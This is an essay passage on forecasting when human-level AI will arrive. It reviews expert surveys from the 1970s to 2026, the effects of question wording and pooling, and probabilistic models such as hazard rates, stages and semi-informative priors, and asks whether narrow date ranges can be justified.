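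The famous optimists of the time were therefore a minority among their colleagues. Good had recently predicted an ultraintelligent machine for about 1994, and Minsky had expected the whole problem to be solved within a generation, but only about a quarter of the respondents expected human-level AI by 1992. The median answer was between 2014 and 2022. It was 2014 if the middle group's answers were spread evenly from 1992 to 2022, and 2022 if everyone in that group meant fifty years.

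AI Impacts' *Michie Survey* notes that it is unclear whether Donald Michie, the AI researcher who reported the poll's results, ran it himself. Michie (1973), in *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence*, wrote that nobody yet had an objective basis for such predictions, so he could only record samples of opinion. Apparently nobody asked the respondents how sure they were, so although about 59% of them had been wrong by 2022, we can't tell how many were badly surprised. Someone who answered "twenty years" may have been nearly certain, or may have thought a hundred years almost as likely.

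### Small polls from 2005 to 2013

Muehlhauser found no other expert survey on the question before Bainbridge's in 2005. AI Impacts summarizes Bainbridge's survey, and Müller and Bostrom describe the next three along with their own.

| Year | Who answered | Event | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 26 technology experts | AI that can do what a human brain does | Median 2085 |
| 2006 | 123 people at AI@50, a conference at Dartmouth College | Machines that simulate every aspect of human intelligence | 23 said within 50 years, 50 said later, 50 said never |
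| 2009 | 21 people at a conference on AGI | Passing a Turing test; doing Nobel-level research | Even odds by 2040; by 2045 |
| 2011 | 35 people at a conference of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute | Human-level machine intelligence, if no catastrophe halts progress | Even odds by 2050 |
| 2012–13 | 170 people from four groups | Machines that can do most human professions as well as a typical person | Even odds by 2040 |

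The AI@50 poll gave an early hint that a question's wording affects the answers. In the poll, 41% of the audience said machines would never simulate every aspect of human intelligence, but only 14% said people would never understand the brain's architecture well enough to simulate human thought on a machine. These answers don't strictly contradict each other, since people might understand how to do something and never do it, but it is unlikely that so many of the audience had this distinction in mind.

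Müller and Bostrom asked experts to assume that science would continue without major disruption, and to give the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of high-level machine intelligence. The median answers were 2022, 2040 and 2075. The median 10% and 90% dates were therefore about fifty years apart, a range several times wider than the ones Simon and Good had offered.

The survey's overall median depends heavily on who replied. Of the 170 answers, 72 came from people who had attended AGI conferences in Oxford, most of whom already thought the field should pursue general intelligence directly. That group's median year for a 50% chance was 2040. The median was 2048 for attendees of a conference on the philosophy of AI, and 2050 for both members of a Greek AI association and highly cited AI authors. The mean of all the answers was 2081, because respondents could name any year up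 to 5000 and a few very distant dates raised it. Some answers are also hard to reconcile. About 18% of respondents ticked a box saying that no method would ever contribute to such machines, but only 4% answered "never" when asked for the year with a 50% chance.

### The AI Impacts surveys

Katja Grace has run much larger surveys since 2016. She and her colleagues write to researchers who have recently published at leading AI venues. They received 738 responses in 2022 and 2,778 in 2023. Grace (2025) wrote in *FAQ* that she had also run a survey in 2024 and that the results were coming soon. AI Impacts had not posted them on its blog by May 2026, so the 2023 figures were still the latest.

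Grace and colleagues fit a gamma distribution, a lopsided curve whose shape depends on two numbers, to each respondent's three answers. For each future year, they average the probability of arrival by that year across all the curves. The headline date is the year in which this average reaches 50%.

A curve with only two adjustable numbers usually can't pass through three points. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, examined the individual fits and found that more than 15% were extremely poor. In the worst fits, the curve matched two of the answers and missed the third, which was always the 10% or the 90% point. One respondent gave a 90% chance of an event within 150 years, but the fitted curve put the chance at 99.98%. Such errors misstate how sure a person was, which matters a good deal when studying the width of forecasts, but they hardly affect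 the average. When Adamczewski refitted the data with curves that pass through all three points, the pooled result barely changed.

| Survey | Even odds that machines can do every task | Years ahead | Even odds that machines can do every occupation | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 45 | 2136 | 120 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 38 | 2164 | 142 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 24 | 2116 | 93 |

The forecast date for AI to be able to do all tasks moved by one year in the six years after 2016, then by thirteen years in the fourteen months after the 2022 survey, a period that included the launch of ChatGPT. A range of ten years on either side of the 2022 survey's date of 2060 would not have included the next survey's date.

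The respondents' forecasts for the near future changed much less. Grace and colleagues also asked about 32 narrower tasks in both rounds, such as folding laundry and writing a good high school history essay. On average, the forecast dates for these tasks moved only one year earlier, and eleven of them moved later. It seems that forecasts of a distant date can change greatly when what researchers see around them changes only modestly.

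The 2023 results could reflect who chose to reply, since only about 15% of those invited did. But the invitation described the topic vaguely as the future of AI progress, and 95% of those who started the survey finished it. Women and people who had studied in Asia were less likely to reply. Those who had studied in Asia expected human-level AI sooner than average, so a representative sample might have given a slightly earlier date. Only 7.6% of respondents said they had thought extensively about when smarter-than-human AI would arrive, so enthusiasts did not make up most of the sample, but most of the other respondents may have had no settled opinion to report.

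### Four wordings of one question

The gap between tasks and occupations appeared in every round, and was 104 years in 2022 and 69 years in 2023. Grace and colleagues offer some possible reasons. They told only the people asked about tasks to assume that science would continue undisturbed. Before the people asked about occupations gave a date for all jobs, they had to estimate when truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers would be automated, and then think of a job that would be among the last to go. Thinking about a job that is so hard to automate may well lead people to give a later date for all jobs.

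Grace and colleagues also varied how they asked for a date. They gave half the respondents fixed probabilities and asked how many years it would take to reach each one, and gave the other half fixed periods, such as ten or twenty years, and asked for the probability of success by then. Respondents asked for years put a 50% chance of machines that can do every task at 17 years, while those asked for probabilities put it at 34. Someone with a definite probability distribution in mind would give consistent answers to both questions.

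The effect also appears in the answers before any fitting or averaging. The table gives the median answers Adamczewski reports for 2023.

| | Years until a 50% chance | Chance within 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| Every task | 20 | 30% |
| Every occupation | 70 | 2% |

Grace and colleagues assigned the questions at random, so the four groups should have held similar opinions. But the median estimated chance of success within twenty years was 50% in one group, 30% in another and 2% in a third.

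Forecasts about ordinary jobs also depend on how the question is asked. When asked for the year with a 50% chance that machines could replace retail salespeople, about 85% of respondents named 2043 or earlier, which implies a chance of at least 50% by 2043. But when Grace and colleagues asked a similar group for the chance by 2043, the median was 50%, so only about half gave an answer that high. One possible explanation is that asking when something will be 90% likely suggests that it will happen, but nobody has established this.

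People who quote the results often leave out these differences. Of the twenty articles Adamczewski examined that cited the 2023 survey, seven reported a date for human-level AI. Six gave only the date for tasks, and one also gave the much later date for occupations. Müller and Bostrom use "high-level machine intelligence" for machines that can do most professions as well as a typical person, while Grace and colleagues use it for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people. Sarma and colleagues mistakenly report Grace and colleagues' results with Müller and Bostrom's definition. The harder milestone, rather than a change of opinion, may explain part of the difference between the 2040 date in Müller and Bostrom's survey and the 2061 date in the 2016 survey.

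Grace accepts that the answers are rough estimates, but defends collecting them. Governments have to base policy on some guess about AI, and she thinks the stated guesses of many well-informed people are often better than the unstated guesses of whoever is deciding. Grace and colleagues add that an average of many poor predictions can be fairly accurate. Averaging helps when people err in different directions, because their errors cancel. But a question's wording tends to shift everyone's answers the same way, so surveying more researchers wouldn't remove the errors it causes.

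### Wide averages from narrow opinions

Suppose five experts are each certain that human-level AI will arrive in a different decade, from the 2030s to the 2070s, and each thinks every year in her decade is equally likely. If we average their probabilities, as Grace and colleagues do, every year from 2030 to 2079 gets 2%. The averaged forecast has a 90% interval of 45 years, although each expert's own interval is nine years wide.

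If five other experts each think all fifty years equally likely, their averaged curve is exactly the same. Anyone who sees only that curve can't tell whether it came from five cautious experts or five overconfident ones, at least four of whom must be wrong.

We can calculate how much of the width comes from disagreement. The variance of a distribution is the average squared distance from its mean. The variance of a pooled average is the average variance of the individual distributions plus the variance of their means. In the first group, each expert's distribution has a variance of about 8.3, and their means (2035, 2045, 2055, 2065 and 2075) have a variance of 200, so disagreement accounts for 96% of the total of 208.3. The second group has the same total variance, but none of it comes from disagreement.

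A different method of pooling can make the range much narrower. Instead of averaging the probabilities for each year, we could take the median of the five experts' probabilities that AI will have arrived by then. For the first group, this gives the third expert's forecast, that AI will arrive in the 2050s, so the pooled range is ten years wide. But the experts disagree as much as before, and the only reason to prefer the third expert's forecast is that it is in the middle.

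Real respondents are less extreme than these five. In 2023, people who were asked to name years for tasks gave median answers of 5 years for a 10% chance, 20 for 50%, and 50 for 90%, so a typical individual range was wide. Disagreement between respondents widens the pooled range further. About 15% expected a 50% chance within seven years, and another 15% didn't expect it for at least fifty. On occupations, respondents split into two clusters about 2080 and 2100, one giving a chance near zero and the other near 100%. Many were so certain that Adamczewski couldn't pool their answers with the geometric mean of the odds, a well-known method, because a single answer of 0% or 100% determines the whole result.

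The choice of method matters for the final range. Adamczewski reports the years by which the pooled chance reaches 20% and 80%:

| Question | Pooling | 20% chance by | 80% chance by | Width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Mean | 2031 | 2110 | 79 years |
| Occupations | Mean | 2051 | 2843 | 792 years |
| Both together | Median | 2048 | 2103 | 55 years |

Adamczewski prefers the last row but says he has very low confidence that the median is better than the mean. For a very short summary, he suggests saying that full automation is "most likely to become feasible between 2048 and 2103". This leaves a 40% chance of a date outside that range, which a reader could easily miss. He also recommends showing how much respondents disagree. For 2048, the middle half gave probabilities from 1% to 60%, though some of that spread is due to the different wordings.

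A reader with no reason to trust one expert more than another should use the width of the averaged forecast. If each of the five experts is equally likely to be right, the chance of arrival in 2035 is one fifth of the first expert's 10%, or 2%, which is what averaging gives. The width of a typical expert's range leaves out the chance that this expert is wrong and another is right.

Two things could justify a narrower date range. The reader may know that some respondents have better evidence than the rest. Or the respondents may each know something different, one about chips and another about algorithms, and could justify a narrower range together than any of them could alone. But they would have to share their reasons, and the surveys mostly collect numbers.

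The narrow band around the curve in the published graph is a 95% confidence interval for the average opinion, so it doesn't justify a narrow range of dates. The band became thinner in 2023 because nearly four times as many people replied. Grace and colleagues point out that the thinner band doesn't mean the respondents' predictions had converged. According to Adamczewski, a band containing 95% of the individual curves would cover almost the whole graph.

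### The panel of 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the most recent of these surveys in April and May 2026, using a standing panel whose members answer repeatedly. The survey's definition of AGI requires a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional, by 2025 standards, in every mainly non-physical occupation.

The median expert gave AGI an 80% chance of arriving before 2100, and the experts' median date, assuming it does, was 2050. Superforecasters, who have a record of unusually accurate predictions, also gave an 80% chance, and their median date was 2047.

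The middle half of the experts' forecast runs from a 25% chance of AGI by 2039 to a 75% chance by 2065. This 26-year range understates their uncertainty because it assumes that AGI comes this century. If we treat the medians as one person's opinion and include the 20% chance that AGI does not come this century, the chance of AGI reaches 25% in about 2042. It reaches 75% in about 2090, if the remaining probability of arrival this century is spread evenly over the years from 2065 to 2100. The middle half is then almost fifty years wide.

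These figures also leave out most of the disagreement among panelists because they are medians, which give only the middle forecast. The panel disagrees strongly on some related questions. Sarma and colleagues report that in 2025 a quarter of its experts gave AI at least an 81% chance of solving a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics, by 2040, while another quarter gave it 30% or less.

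Comparing this survey with the one from 2023 shows how much a forecast date depends on the question asked. The panel's milestone excludes physical work, so it should be easier to reach than machines that can do every task. Yet the panel's median date is three years later than the 2023 survey's, even though AI had improved enormously in between. The respondents, the condition and the event were all different, so we can't conclude that experts had become more cautious. The Forecasting Research Institute's write-up also describes the milestone in two ways. In the main text, a system must beat a 90th-percentile professional, but in a footnote it must beat the best human performance, which sounds considerably harder.

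When researchers have repeated the same question, recent answers have moved towards earlier dates or larger effects. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, an 80,000 Hours review of five kinds of experts, found that every group had shortened its estimates in recent years and that none of the forecasts seemed especially reliable. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel twice, nine months apart, how large AI's impact would be by 2040 on a ten-level scale. The experts' average rose by only 0.2 levels. Many individual forecasts changed more than the averages did. Across the experts, superforecasters and members of the public, 15% of panelists raised their forecast by more than one level and 11% lowered it by more than one level.

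Answers like these can't support a narrow range. A ten-year range around the date from one wording would exclude the date that similar people gave under another, and the surveys don't show which wording brings out what people really believe. Even if one question is better than the rest, as it might be if respondents find tasks easier to think about than occupations, the people who answered it still disagreed with each other.

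Changes between rounds are more reliable than the dates themselves, because each group answers the same question and any constant effect of the wording cancels out. Between 2022 and 2023, the dates for both tasks and occupations moved earlier, which is good evidence that AI researchers' expectations changed. The comparison between 2016 and 2022 is inconclusive, because the date for tasks moved one year earlier while the date for occupations moved 28 years later.

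## What would justify a narrow range in theory

Collections and surveys record the ranges people have given, but not how wide a range should be, given how much the forecaster knows about the route to human-level AI. To work that out, we can assume a forecaster knows particular things, use probability theory to calculate the resulting spread of dates, and then ask whether anyone knows that much.

### One step or many

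Suppose a forecaster knows only that the hazard rate is constant. If her median is thirty years away, the rate is about 2.3% a year, and her 90% interval runs from about 2 years to 130. A different rate would move both ends, but the far end would still be about 58 times as distant as the near end. The next ten years get more of her probability than any other ten-year period, but only about 21%.

Her range is wide even though she knows the hazard rate exactly. The trouble is that waiting brings AI no closer.

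Now suppose that researchers must complete several stages in order, each with the same constant hazard rate, and that the lengths of the stages are independent. Slow stages and fast ones then partly cancel out. If the total averages thirty years, its standard deviation (roughly the typical distance from the average) is thirty years divided by the square root of the number of stages.

| Stages | Average length of each | Standard deviation of the total | 90% interval |
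|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 years | 30 years | 1.5 to 90 years |
| 4 | 7.5 years | 15 years | 10 to 58 years |
| 10 | 3 years | 9.5 years | 16 to 47 years |
| 100 | 3.6 months | 3 years | 25 to 35 years |

Ten stages still leave an interval 31 years wide. To justify a ten-year interval centered thirty years ahead, the forecaster needs about a hundred stages. If she knew the length of each stage to within about a third either way, as a manager of familiar work might, ten stages would give an interval nearly that narrow.

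The calculation also assumes that she knows how many stages there are. Suppose each takes three years on average, but she thinks any number from 1 to 19 is equally likely. The average total is still thirty years, but the standard deviation doubles to 19 years. Or suppose that whenever researchers finish a stage, she thinks there is a one-in-ten chance that it was the last. She still expects ten stages on average, but her distribution is identical to the one for a single stage in the top row of the table. The researchers' progress doesn't narrow her range because she never learns how much is left.

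Anything that speeds up or slows down every stage has a similar effect. Suppose a change in funding is equally likely to make all ten stages take half as long as expected or one and a half times as long. The standard deviation rises from 9.5 years to 18. Dividing the work into more stages hardly helps, because the standard deviation cannot fall below 15 years however many stages there are.

### Routine work and insight

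Being able to list the stages depends on whether the work is routine or needs insight. Armstrong and Sotala add that people estimate routine work well as long as they aren't running the project themselves. Video game publishers often announce release dates that are too early, but the dates are seldom ridiculous, even though making a game takes a lot of creative work. Their extreme example of routine work is the growth of computing power, because the efforts of many engineers average out much as the hundred stages do.

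A forecaster who treats AI as routine work first has to show that it needs no new ideas. Armstrong and Sotala found that people who derived dates from computing power often skipped this step. They thought that scanning a human brain and simulating it on a computer was among the few approaches for which this had been shown convincingly. Even for that approach, the computing power required is unclear. The *Frequently Asked Questions* for The Uncertain Future, a web tool that Rayhawk and colleagues built, says that a simulated brain might run on existing hardware or might need a computer a billion times faster than the best supercomputer of the day. If computers double in speed every year, that difference alone adds about thirty years to the range of possible dates.

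When AI does need a new idea, forecasters may not know what kind of idea to look for. Armstrong and Sotala suggest that things would be easier if several insights could each lead to AI. That would bring the date closer, but the range would be just as wide in proportion. If any one of five independent insights would be enough, and each would take 150 years on average, the earliest would arrive after 30 years on average. The far end of the 90% interval would still be 58 times as distant as the near end. The range becomes narrower in proportion only when researchers must complete several steps one after another.

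Their example of an insight whose timing nobody could predict was a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a statement about prime numbers that Bernhard Riemann published in 1859. AI Impacts' *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* (2020) used notable conjectures found on Wikipedia to estimate how long such problems stay open. The results fit a constant 0.7% chance each year that a conjecture is solved, or a half-life of about 100 years, though AI Impacts warns that various biases probably distort them. At that rate, an old open conjecture is no more likely to be solved in a given year than a new one. Someone applying the rate in 1859 would have given 1866 to 2291 as the 90% interval for a proof.

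The proof of the Riemann hypothesis came on 20 November 2026 from Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, working with its model Claude. Alpöge wrote in his announcement, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, that he had steered the work towards combining two quite different ideas and that Claude far outpaced him near the end. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets computers check mathematical arguments. The Lean FRO and the Mathlib Initiative, which support Lean and its mathematics library, certified it the next day, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

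Experts had expected the proof to take longer. In Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge*, Jonathan Keating of Oxford says he never thought he would live to see a proof of even the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a step towards the full one. An OpenAI model proved the quasi-Riemann hypothesis on 6 October. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* quotes the mathematician Terence Tao saying in March that people prized such problems partly because they were "pretty sure" a solution would need new mathematics or a new connection between fields. Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz also quotes, wrote that one week before the proof appeared, forecasters still expected it in 2035.

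If 2035 was those forecasters' median, they weren't necessarily overconfident, because a median doesn't show how much probability they gave to 2026. For example, a forecast with a constant hazard rate and a median nine years away gives about 7% to the first year. But a narrow range around 2035 would have been wrong, even though the intermediate milestone had already been reached.

The proof also shows a weakness in constant hazard rates. Since September 2026, according to Hindustan Times, mathematicians have used AI to solve hundreds of long-standing problems. A rate of 0.7% a year could hardly produce that many solutions at once. Better AI raised the rate for many conjectures at the same time, just as a change in funding can speed up or slow down every stage of a project. An optimist could argue that AI is turning insight into routine work, so any ideas still missing from AI itself may now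 come sooner. That is a good reason to move a forecast earlier, but a weaker reason to narrow its range, since the forecasters Yudkowsky mentions didn't see the change coming a week ahead.

### Starting from almost no information

So far the forecaster has known the hazard rate. If she doesn't, she can use the rule of succession, proposed by the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. She assumes that each year has the same unknown chance of success and starts by treating every value from 0 to 100% as equally likely. After *n* years in a row without success, the rule puts the chance of success in the next year at 1/(*n* + 2), as if she had also seen one success and one more failure.

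*Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021), a report for Open Philanthropy, applied the rule to AGI. If serious attempts began in 1956, there had been 64 years of failure by the end of 2020, so the chance of success in 2021 was 1/66. The chance of sixteen more years of failure, through the end of 2036, is 65/66 × 66/67 × … × 80/81, which simplifies to 65/81, or about 80%. The chance of AGI by 2036 is therefore about 20%.

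The same rule puts the median 65 years after 2020. The 90% interval runs from a little over 3 years to more than 1,200, so the far end is 361 times as distant as the near end. The ratio was 58 when the forecaster knew the hazard rate.

Davidson used this calculation mainly to show its flaws. In 1956 the rule would have given a 50% chance of AGI in the first year and 91% within ten years, although ambitious research projects rarely succeed that fast. The answer also depends on the unit of time. If each attempt is a month instead of a year, the ten-year chance rises to 99%.

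To avoid this, Davidson let forecasters choose a more realistic chance of success in the first year, when serious attempts began, what counts as one attempt, and how confident they are in their initial estimate. For example, fifty failures might lower an initial estimate of 1 in 100 to 1 in 150, or only to 1 in 105 if they are much more confident in it. Davidson calls the result a semi-informative prior. A prior is what someone believes before considering further evidence, and this one includes only a little information about AI.

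The table gives the chance of AGI by 2036 for several starting dates. The top row uses Laplace's rule, and the others use Davidson's lower starting chances.

| Chance in the first year | Attempts began in 2000 | 1956 | 1650 | 5000 BC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 43% | 20% | 4.1% | 0.2% |
| 1 in 100 | 12% | 8.9% | 3.3% | 0.2% |
| 1 in 300 | 4.8% | 4.2% | 2.3% | 0.2% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.5% | 1.5% | 1.2% | 0.2% |

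Each starting date has some justification. Computing power comparable to the brain's first became affordable in about 2000, AI research got its name in 1956, philosophers tried to represent thought with symbols from about 1650, and people have always tried to save themselves work. With Laplace's rule, moving the start from 1956 to 2000 more than doubles the estimated chance of AGI. With a first-year chance of 1 in 300, the move makes little difference, because someone who expected a long wait learns little from early failures. After 64 years without AGI, their estimate for the next year has only fallen to 1 in 364. Davidson concludes that the failure to build AGI so far is weak evidence against its arriving soon.

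The last column is misleading because the world made much less technological progress in a year around 5000 BC than it does now. When Davidson weighted each year according to its progress, a start in 5000 BC and a first-year chance of 1 in 300 gave 3.1% instead of 0.2%.

He took 1 in 300 as his central estimate after looking at several reference classes. One was a list of eleven ambitious goals that scientific fields had achieved, with a median time of 75 years. Another was notable mathematical conjectures, which suggested about 1 in 170. He called all these arguments fairly weak. He also tried counting attempts by growth in research labor or computing power instead of by calendar years. This raised the chance of AGI by 2036 from 4% to 8% for research labor and 15% for computing power. His overall estimate was 8%, and he considered 1% to 18% plausible. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative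 priors over AI timelines”* (2022), a summary of the method, reports that his combined distribution reaches 10% in about 2044 and doesn't reach 50% until after 2100.

A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* called the method useless because nobody can say what a "first trial" at building AGI was, let alone how likely it was to succeed. Davidson partly avoids this problem by choosing the chance of success over several decades and working backwards to the chance in the first year. But his choice still depends on his judgment about which past projects resemble AGI.

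The very wide range comes from Davidson's method rather than from a discovery about AI. He notes that the method can't represent the belief that AGI will probably arrive between 2050 and 2070 and probably not before or after. It spreads probability fairly evenly because it leaves out all evidence about how close researchers are. Anyone who has such evidence can reasonably hold a narrower range.

Davidson also tried requiring several independent achievements for AGI. Even with a hundred, the chance of AGI by 2036 rose only from 4.2% to 6.9%. In the earlier example, a hundred stages gave a ten-year interval because the forecaster knew all hundred remained and how long each would take on average. In Davidson's version, the forecaster doesn't know how hard each achievement is, and for all she knows, only one is left.

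He meant the result as a starting point for people with more evidence. To get from his 8% to even odds of AGI by 2036, a forecaster needs evidence about 11.5 times as likely to appear if AGI arrives by then as if it doesn't. To reach 90%, the evidence must be about a hundred times as likely. AI progress since 2021 could well meet the first requirement, but the second is much harder to meet.

### Estimating the parts separately

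Davidson left out the details of how people might build AI, but The Uncertain Future, a program that Rayhawk and colleagues presented in 2009, included many of them. Users gave probability distributions for the growth of computing power, the risk of nuclear war, how much computing power a model of the brain would need, and whether people might speed up science by making themselves more intelligent. They could look at experts' opinions on subjects they knew little about. The program then simulated possible futures until AI arrived, a catastrophe happened or the year reached 2070.

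For most quantities, The Uncertain Future used the same kind of log-normal curve that Legg chose for his forecast. Its makers explained that this curve results from multiplying many independent factors, and that it suits quantities people know only to within some orders of magnitude. Multiplying such quantities increases the uncertainty. Suppose we multiply three quantities, each uncertain by a factor of ten either way. If the errors are independent, the product is uncertain by a factor of about 54 either way, at the same level of confidence. If the errors always go in the same direction, the factor is 1,000.

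Adding stages and combining these parts both increase the spread, but adding stages makes it smaller in proportion to the total. Ten stages have a standard deviation of 9.5 years, compared with three years for one stage, but the total is ten times as long. Multiplying quantities does not reduce the proportional spread in this way. This helps explain why so many users found that their main story had less than half of their total probability.

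The program treated all the answers as independent, and its makers knew this was unrealistic. For instance, someone who learned that a simulated brain had to copy every neuron would raise her estimates of both the computing power and the scanning technology it needed. A user who was too optimistic about technology in general would err in the same direction on many questions. These connections make very early and very late dates more likely than the program reported.

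Splitting a forecast into parts doesn't always improve it, since someone's overall impression may reflect information that the parts leave out. Forecasters who used this method mainly recommended having two estimates to compare. If the estimate built from parts differs greatly from the overall impression, at least one must be wrong. Two people who disagree about the date can also find out which part they disagree about.

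### Whether humility means a later date

People often say that a forecaster who might be wrong should spread her probability more evenly and expect AI later. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Yudkowsky has an invented character, Humbali, make this argument in terms of entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is. Yudkowsky seems to expect AI well before 2050, so he puts more probability on each of the early years than Open Philanthropy's 2020 report did, and his distribution has lower entropy. Humbali argues that if Yudkowsky admits he may be wrong, he should move towards maximum entropy, and therefore towards a later date.

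Yudkowsky answers with a forecast whose median is 50,000 years away. Someone might reach it by observing that our species has gone at least 50,000 years without building AGI and guessing that it will need about as long again. This forecast has much higher entropy than one with a median of thirty years. But it implies about 99% confidence that AGI won't arrive in the next thousand years, and even Humbali agrees that this is overconfident.

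The example works because entropy has no upper limit when there is no last possible year, so a forecaster can always increase it by moving her median later. To get a definite answer from maximum entropy, she first has to set a constraint, such as a final year or an average wait, and that choice largely determines the date.

The answer also depends on the scale used for time. Suppose we know only that AI will arrive between one year and a thousand years from now. If arrival is equally likely in every year, the chance that it happens within thirty years is 3%. If arrival is equally likely in every doubling of the wait, the chance is 49%. Both assumptions seem like natural ways to express ignorance.

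Humbali then retreats to a median of about thirty years, with the probability spread over the next century. He says nobody could be less certain than that, because a wider spread would mean AGI probably won't arrive within thirty years, and a narrower one would mean it probably will. Yudkowsky replies that this is another guess, based on reasoning he has already rejected. His point is fair, because even odds at thirty years are no more neutral than even odds at fifteen or sixty.

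Humbali would have a better argument if he stopped appealing to entropy and asked what Yudkowsky would believe if his way of thinking about AI turned out to be wrong. Forecaster A from the first chapter put 90% on a ten-year window and spread the rest over the other ninety years of the century. Suppose that window is the next ten years, and she now sees a 25% chance that her whole model is wrong, in which case she would believe in a constant hazard rate with a thirty-year median.

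Her probability for the window falls from 90% to 73%, and the time by which she is 95% sure AI will have arrived moves from 55 years to 84. But her median barely changes, rising from 5.6 years to 6.9. If someone with a median of 100 years and a constant hazard rate had the same doubt and the same second opinion, her median would fall to about 73 years. Doubt about a narrow forecast usually widens it, but it can move the median in either direction, depending on what the forecaster would believe instead.

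Yudkowsky says he already allows for being wrong in either direction, because he has a range around his unstated median. That range covers mistakes about dates within his own picture of AI, but it doesn't fully cover the possibility that the picture itself is wrong. Without deferring to anyone, he also moves his dates a little later because events have tended to take longer than his intuition suggested. This is a more useful kind of humility, since it uses evidence about the direction of his errors.

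The Uncertain Future advised users to widen their distributions because people tend to be overconfident, but not to shift their estimates just to be cautious. It said caution belongs in decisions, because a person who fears an outcome can prepare for it without believing it is more likely. It also described underconfidence as a less serious mistake than overconfidence. Under the logarithmic score, giving 5% to an event that doesn't happen loses 0.07 bits, while giving one in a million to an event that does happen loses about 20.

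### Declining to give one number

Some people think a single probability doesn't show how little they know. They might give 50% both to heads on a fair coin and to AI by a certain date, although they understand coins well and hardly understand AI. Nielsen, in *What should a reasonable person believe about the Singularity?*, tried to avoid this by giving ranges of probabilities. He thought a reasonable person could put the chance of human-level AI within a century anywhere from 10% to 90%. Going much outside that range would require a deep understanding of human thought that he believed nobody had. He gave the same range for the chance that such an AI would then rapidly improve itself, and 20% to 90% for the chance that this would transform the world. Multiplying the three ranges gives 0.2% to 73% for the whole sequence.

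A commenter noticed that the result depended on the number of steps. Splitting the last step in two and giving each half a range of 20% to 90%, for example, changes that step's range to 4% to 81%. Nielsen replied that splitting a step changes nothing, because the probabilities of the two halves must multiply to the probability of the original step. The commenter agreed, but said that Nielsen seemed to choose much the same generous range for any uncertain step, however small. Another commenter thought the honest range might be 0.0001% to 99%, which is so wide that it amounts to "maybe".

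Philosophers have developed a stricter version, called imprecise probability, in which a person holds a set of distributions and accepts only what all of them imply. Suppose the distributions in her set give AI by 2040 a chance of anywhere from 10% to 70%. If a ticket pays a dollar if AI arrives by 2040, she would buy it for up to ten cents and sell it for seventy cents or more, but would do neither at prices in between.

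Bayesians, who treat probabilities as degrees of belief and revise them as evidence comes in, reply that it is very hard to avoid having probabilities, even if you never state them. The Uncertain Future's makers gave the example of someone who looks for cars before crossing a road but doesn't look up for falling anvils. She clearly thinks cars are more likely, though she has no statistics on anvils. They also cited Dutch book arguments, which show that people whose probabilities don't fit together will accept bets that together are certain to lose money. If someone gives 60% to AI by 2050 and 60% to no AI by 2050, she will pay sixty cents for a ticket that pays a dollar on each outcome. Exactly one ticket will pay out, so she loses twenty cents whatever happens.

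This argument doesn't work against the person with a range of 10% to 70%, because she can refuse both bets. She has difficulty when she must choose, as a student must when deciding whether to start a six-year doctorate. The Bayesians are right that she needs some way of weighing the dates, but her weights may be poor. Yudkowsky, himself a Bayesian, expects this of most people's probabilities for AI dates.

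The two approaches lead to much the same conclusion about narrow ranges. Suppose a forecaster takes three models seriously, and each gives a 90% chance that AI will arrive in a particular decade, with a different decade for each model. If she uses imprecise probabilities, her chance for each decade ranges from almost zero to 90%. If she is a Bayesian who trusts the models equally, she gives each decade a little over 30%. Either way, she cannot say that AI will probably arrive in any particular one of the three decades.

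### When a narrow range is reasonable

Yudkowsky also defends people who concentrate their probability in a narrow range. A distribution describes what one person doesn't know, and someone else may know more. He therefore thinks it is a mistake to criticize people just because their ranges are narrower than one's own, since learning how the world works means ruling things out. If two people have narrow ranges that don't overlap, he advises them to look for a test whose result their models predict differently.

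A narrow range is easiest to justify when AI is close. In the example of ten stages of three years each, once researchers have finished nine and know that only one is left, the 90% interval runs from about two months to nine years. A forecaster who can't list any stages can also justify a narrow range if she has strong evidence that the hazard rate is high. At 50% a year, AI has a 94% chance of arriving within the next four years, which makes her forecast easy to check.

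A forecaster needs to know much more to justify a narrow range far in the future. To put 90% on the decade that begins twenty years from now, she must be at least 90% sure that AI won't arrive in the next twenty years. A constant hazard rate with a thirty-year median gives that decade only 13%. To go from 13% to 90%, she needs evidence that is about sixty times as likely if AI arrives in that decade as if it arrives at any other time. The evidence would have to count against both an early breakthrough and a long delay. An obstacle that will take at least twenty years to remove would rule out the early dates, but she would still need a reason to expect AI soon after its removal. Yudkowsky compares the problem to predicting a pandemic. People could see that a serious one would come eventually, but he thinks that even in October 2019 nobody could have said it would start in November.

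## How often the truth falls inside stated ranges

A forecaster who gives a narrow range is claiming to know a lot. Psychologists have tested such claims for more than fifty years by asking people to give ranges for quantities that can be looked up, such as the length of the Nile, and counting how many contain the right answer.

### Ranges that should hold 98% of the answers

The classic study is Alpert and Raiffa's *A progress report on the training of probability assessors* (1969). In experiments of this type, people give a low number and a high number, with a 1% chance, in their view, that the truth is below the low one and a 1% chance that it is above the high one. The range between the two should contain 98% of the true values. People also give a narrower range that they think has an even chance of containing the truth. A blog post, *An idea for getting approximately calibrated 50 subjective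 probability ranges* (2025), quotes Alpert and Raiffa's result for these narrower ranges, which contained only a third of the true values instead of half.

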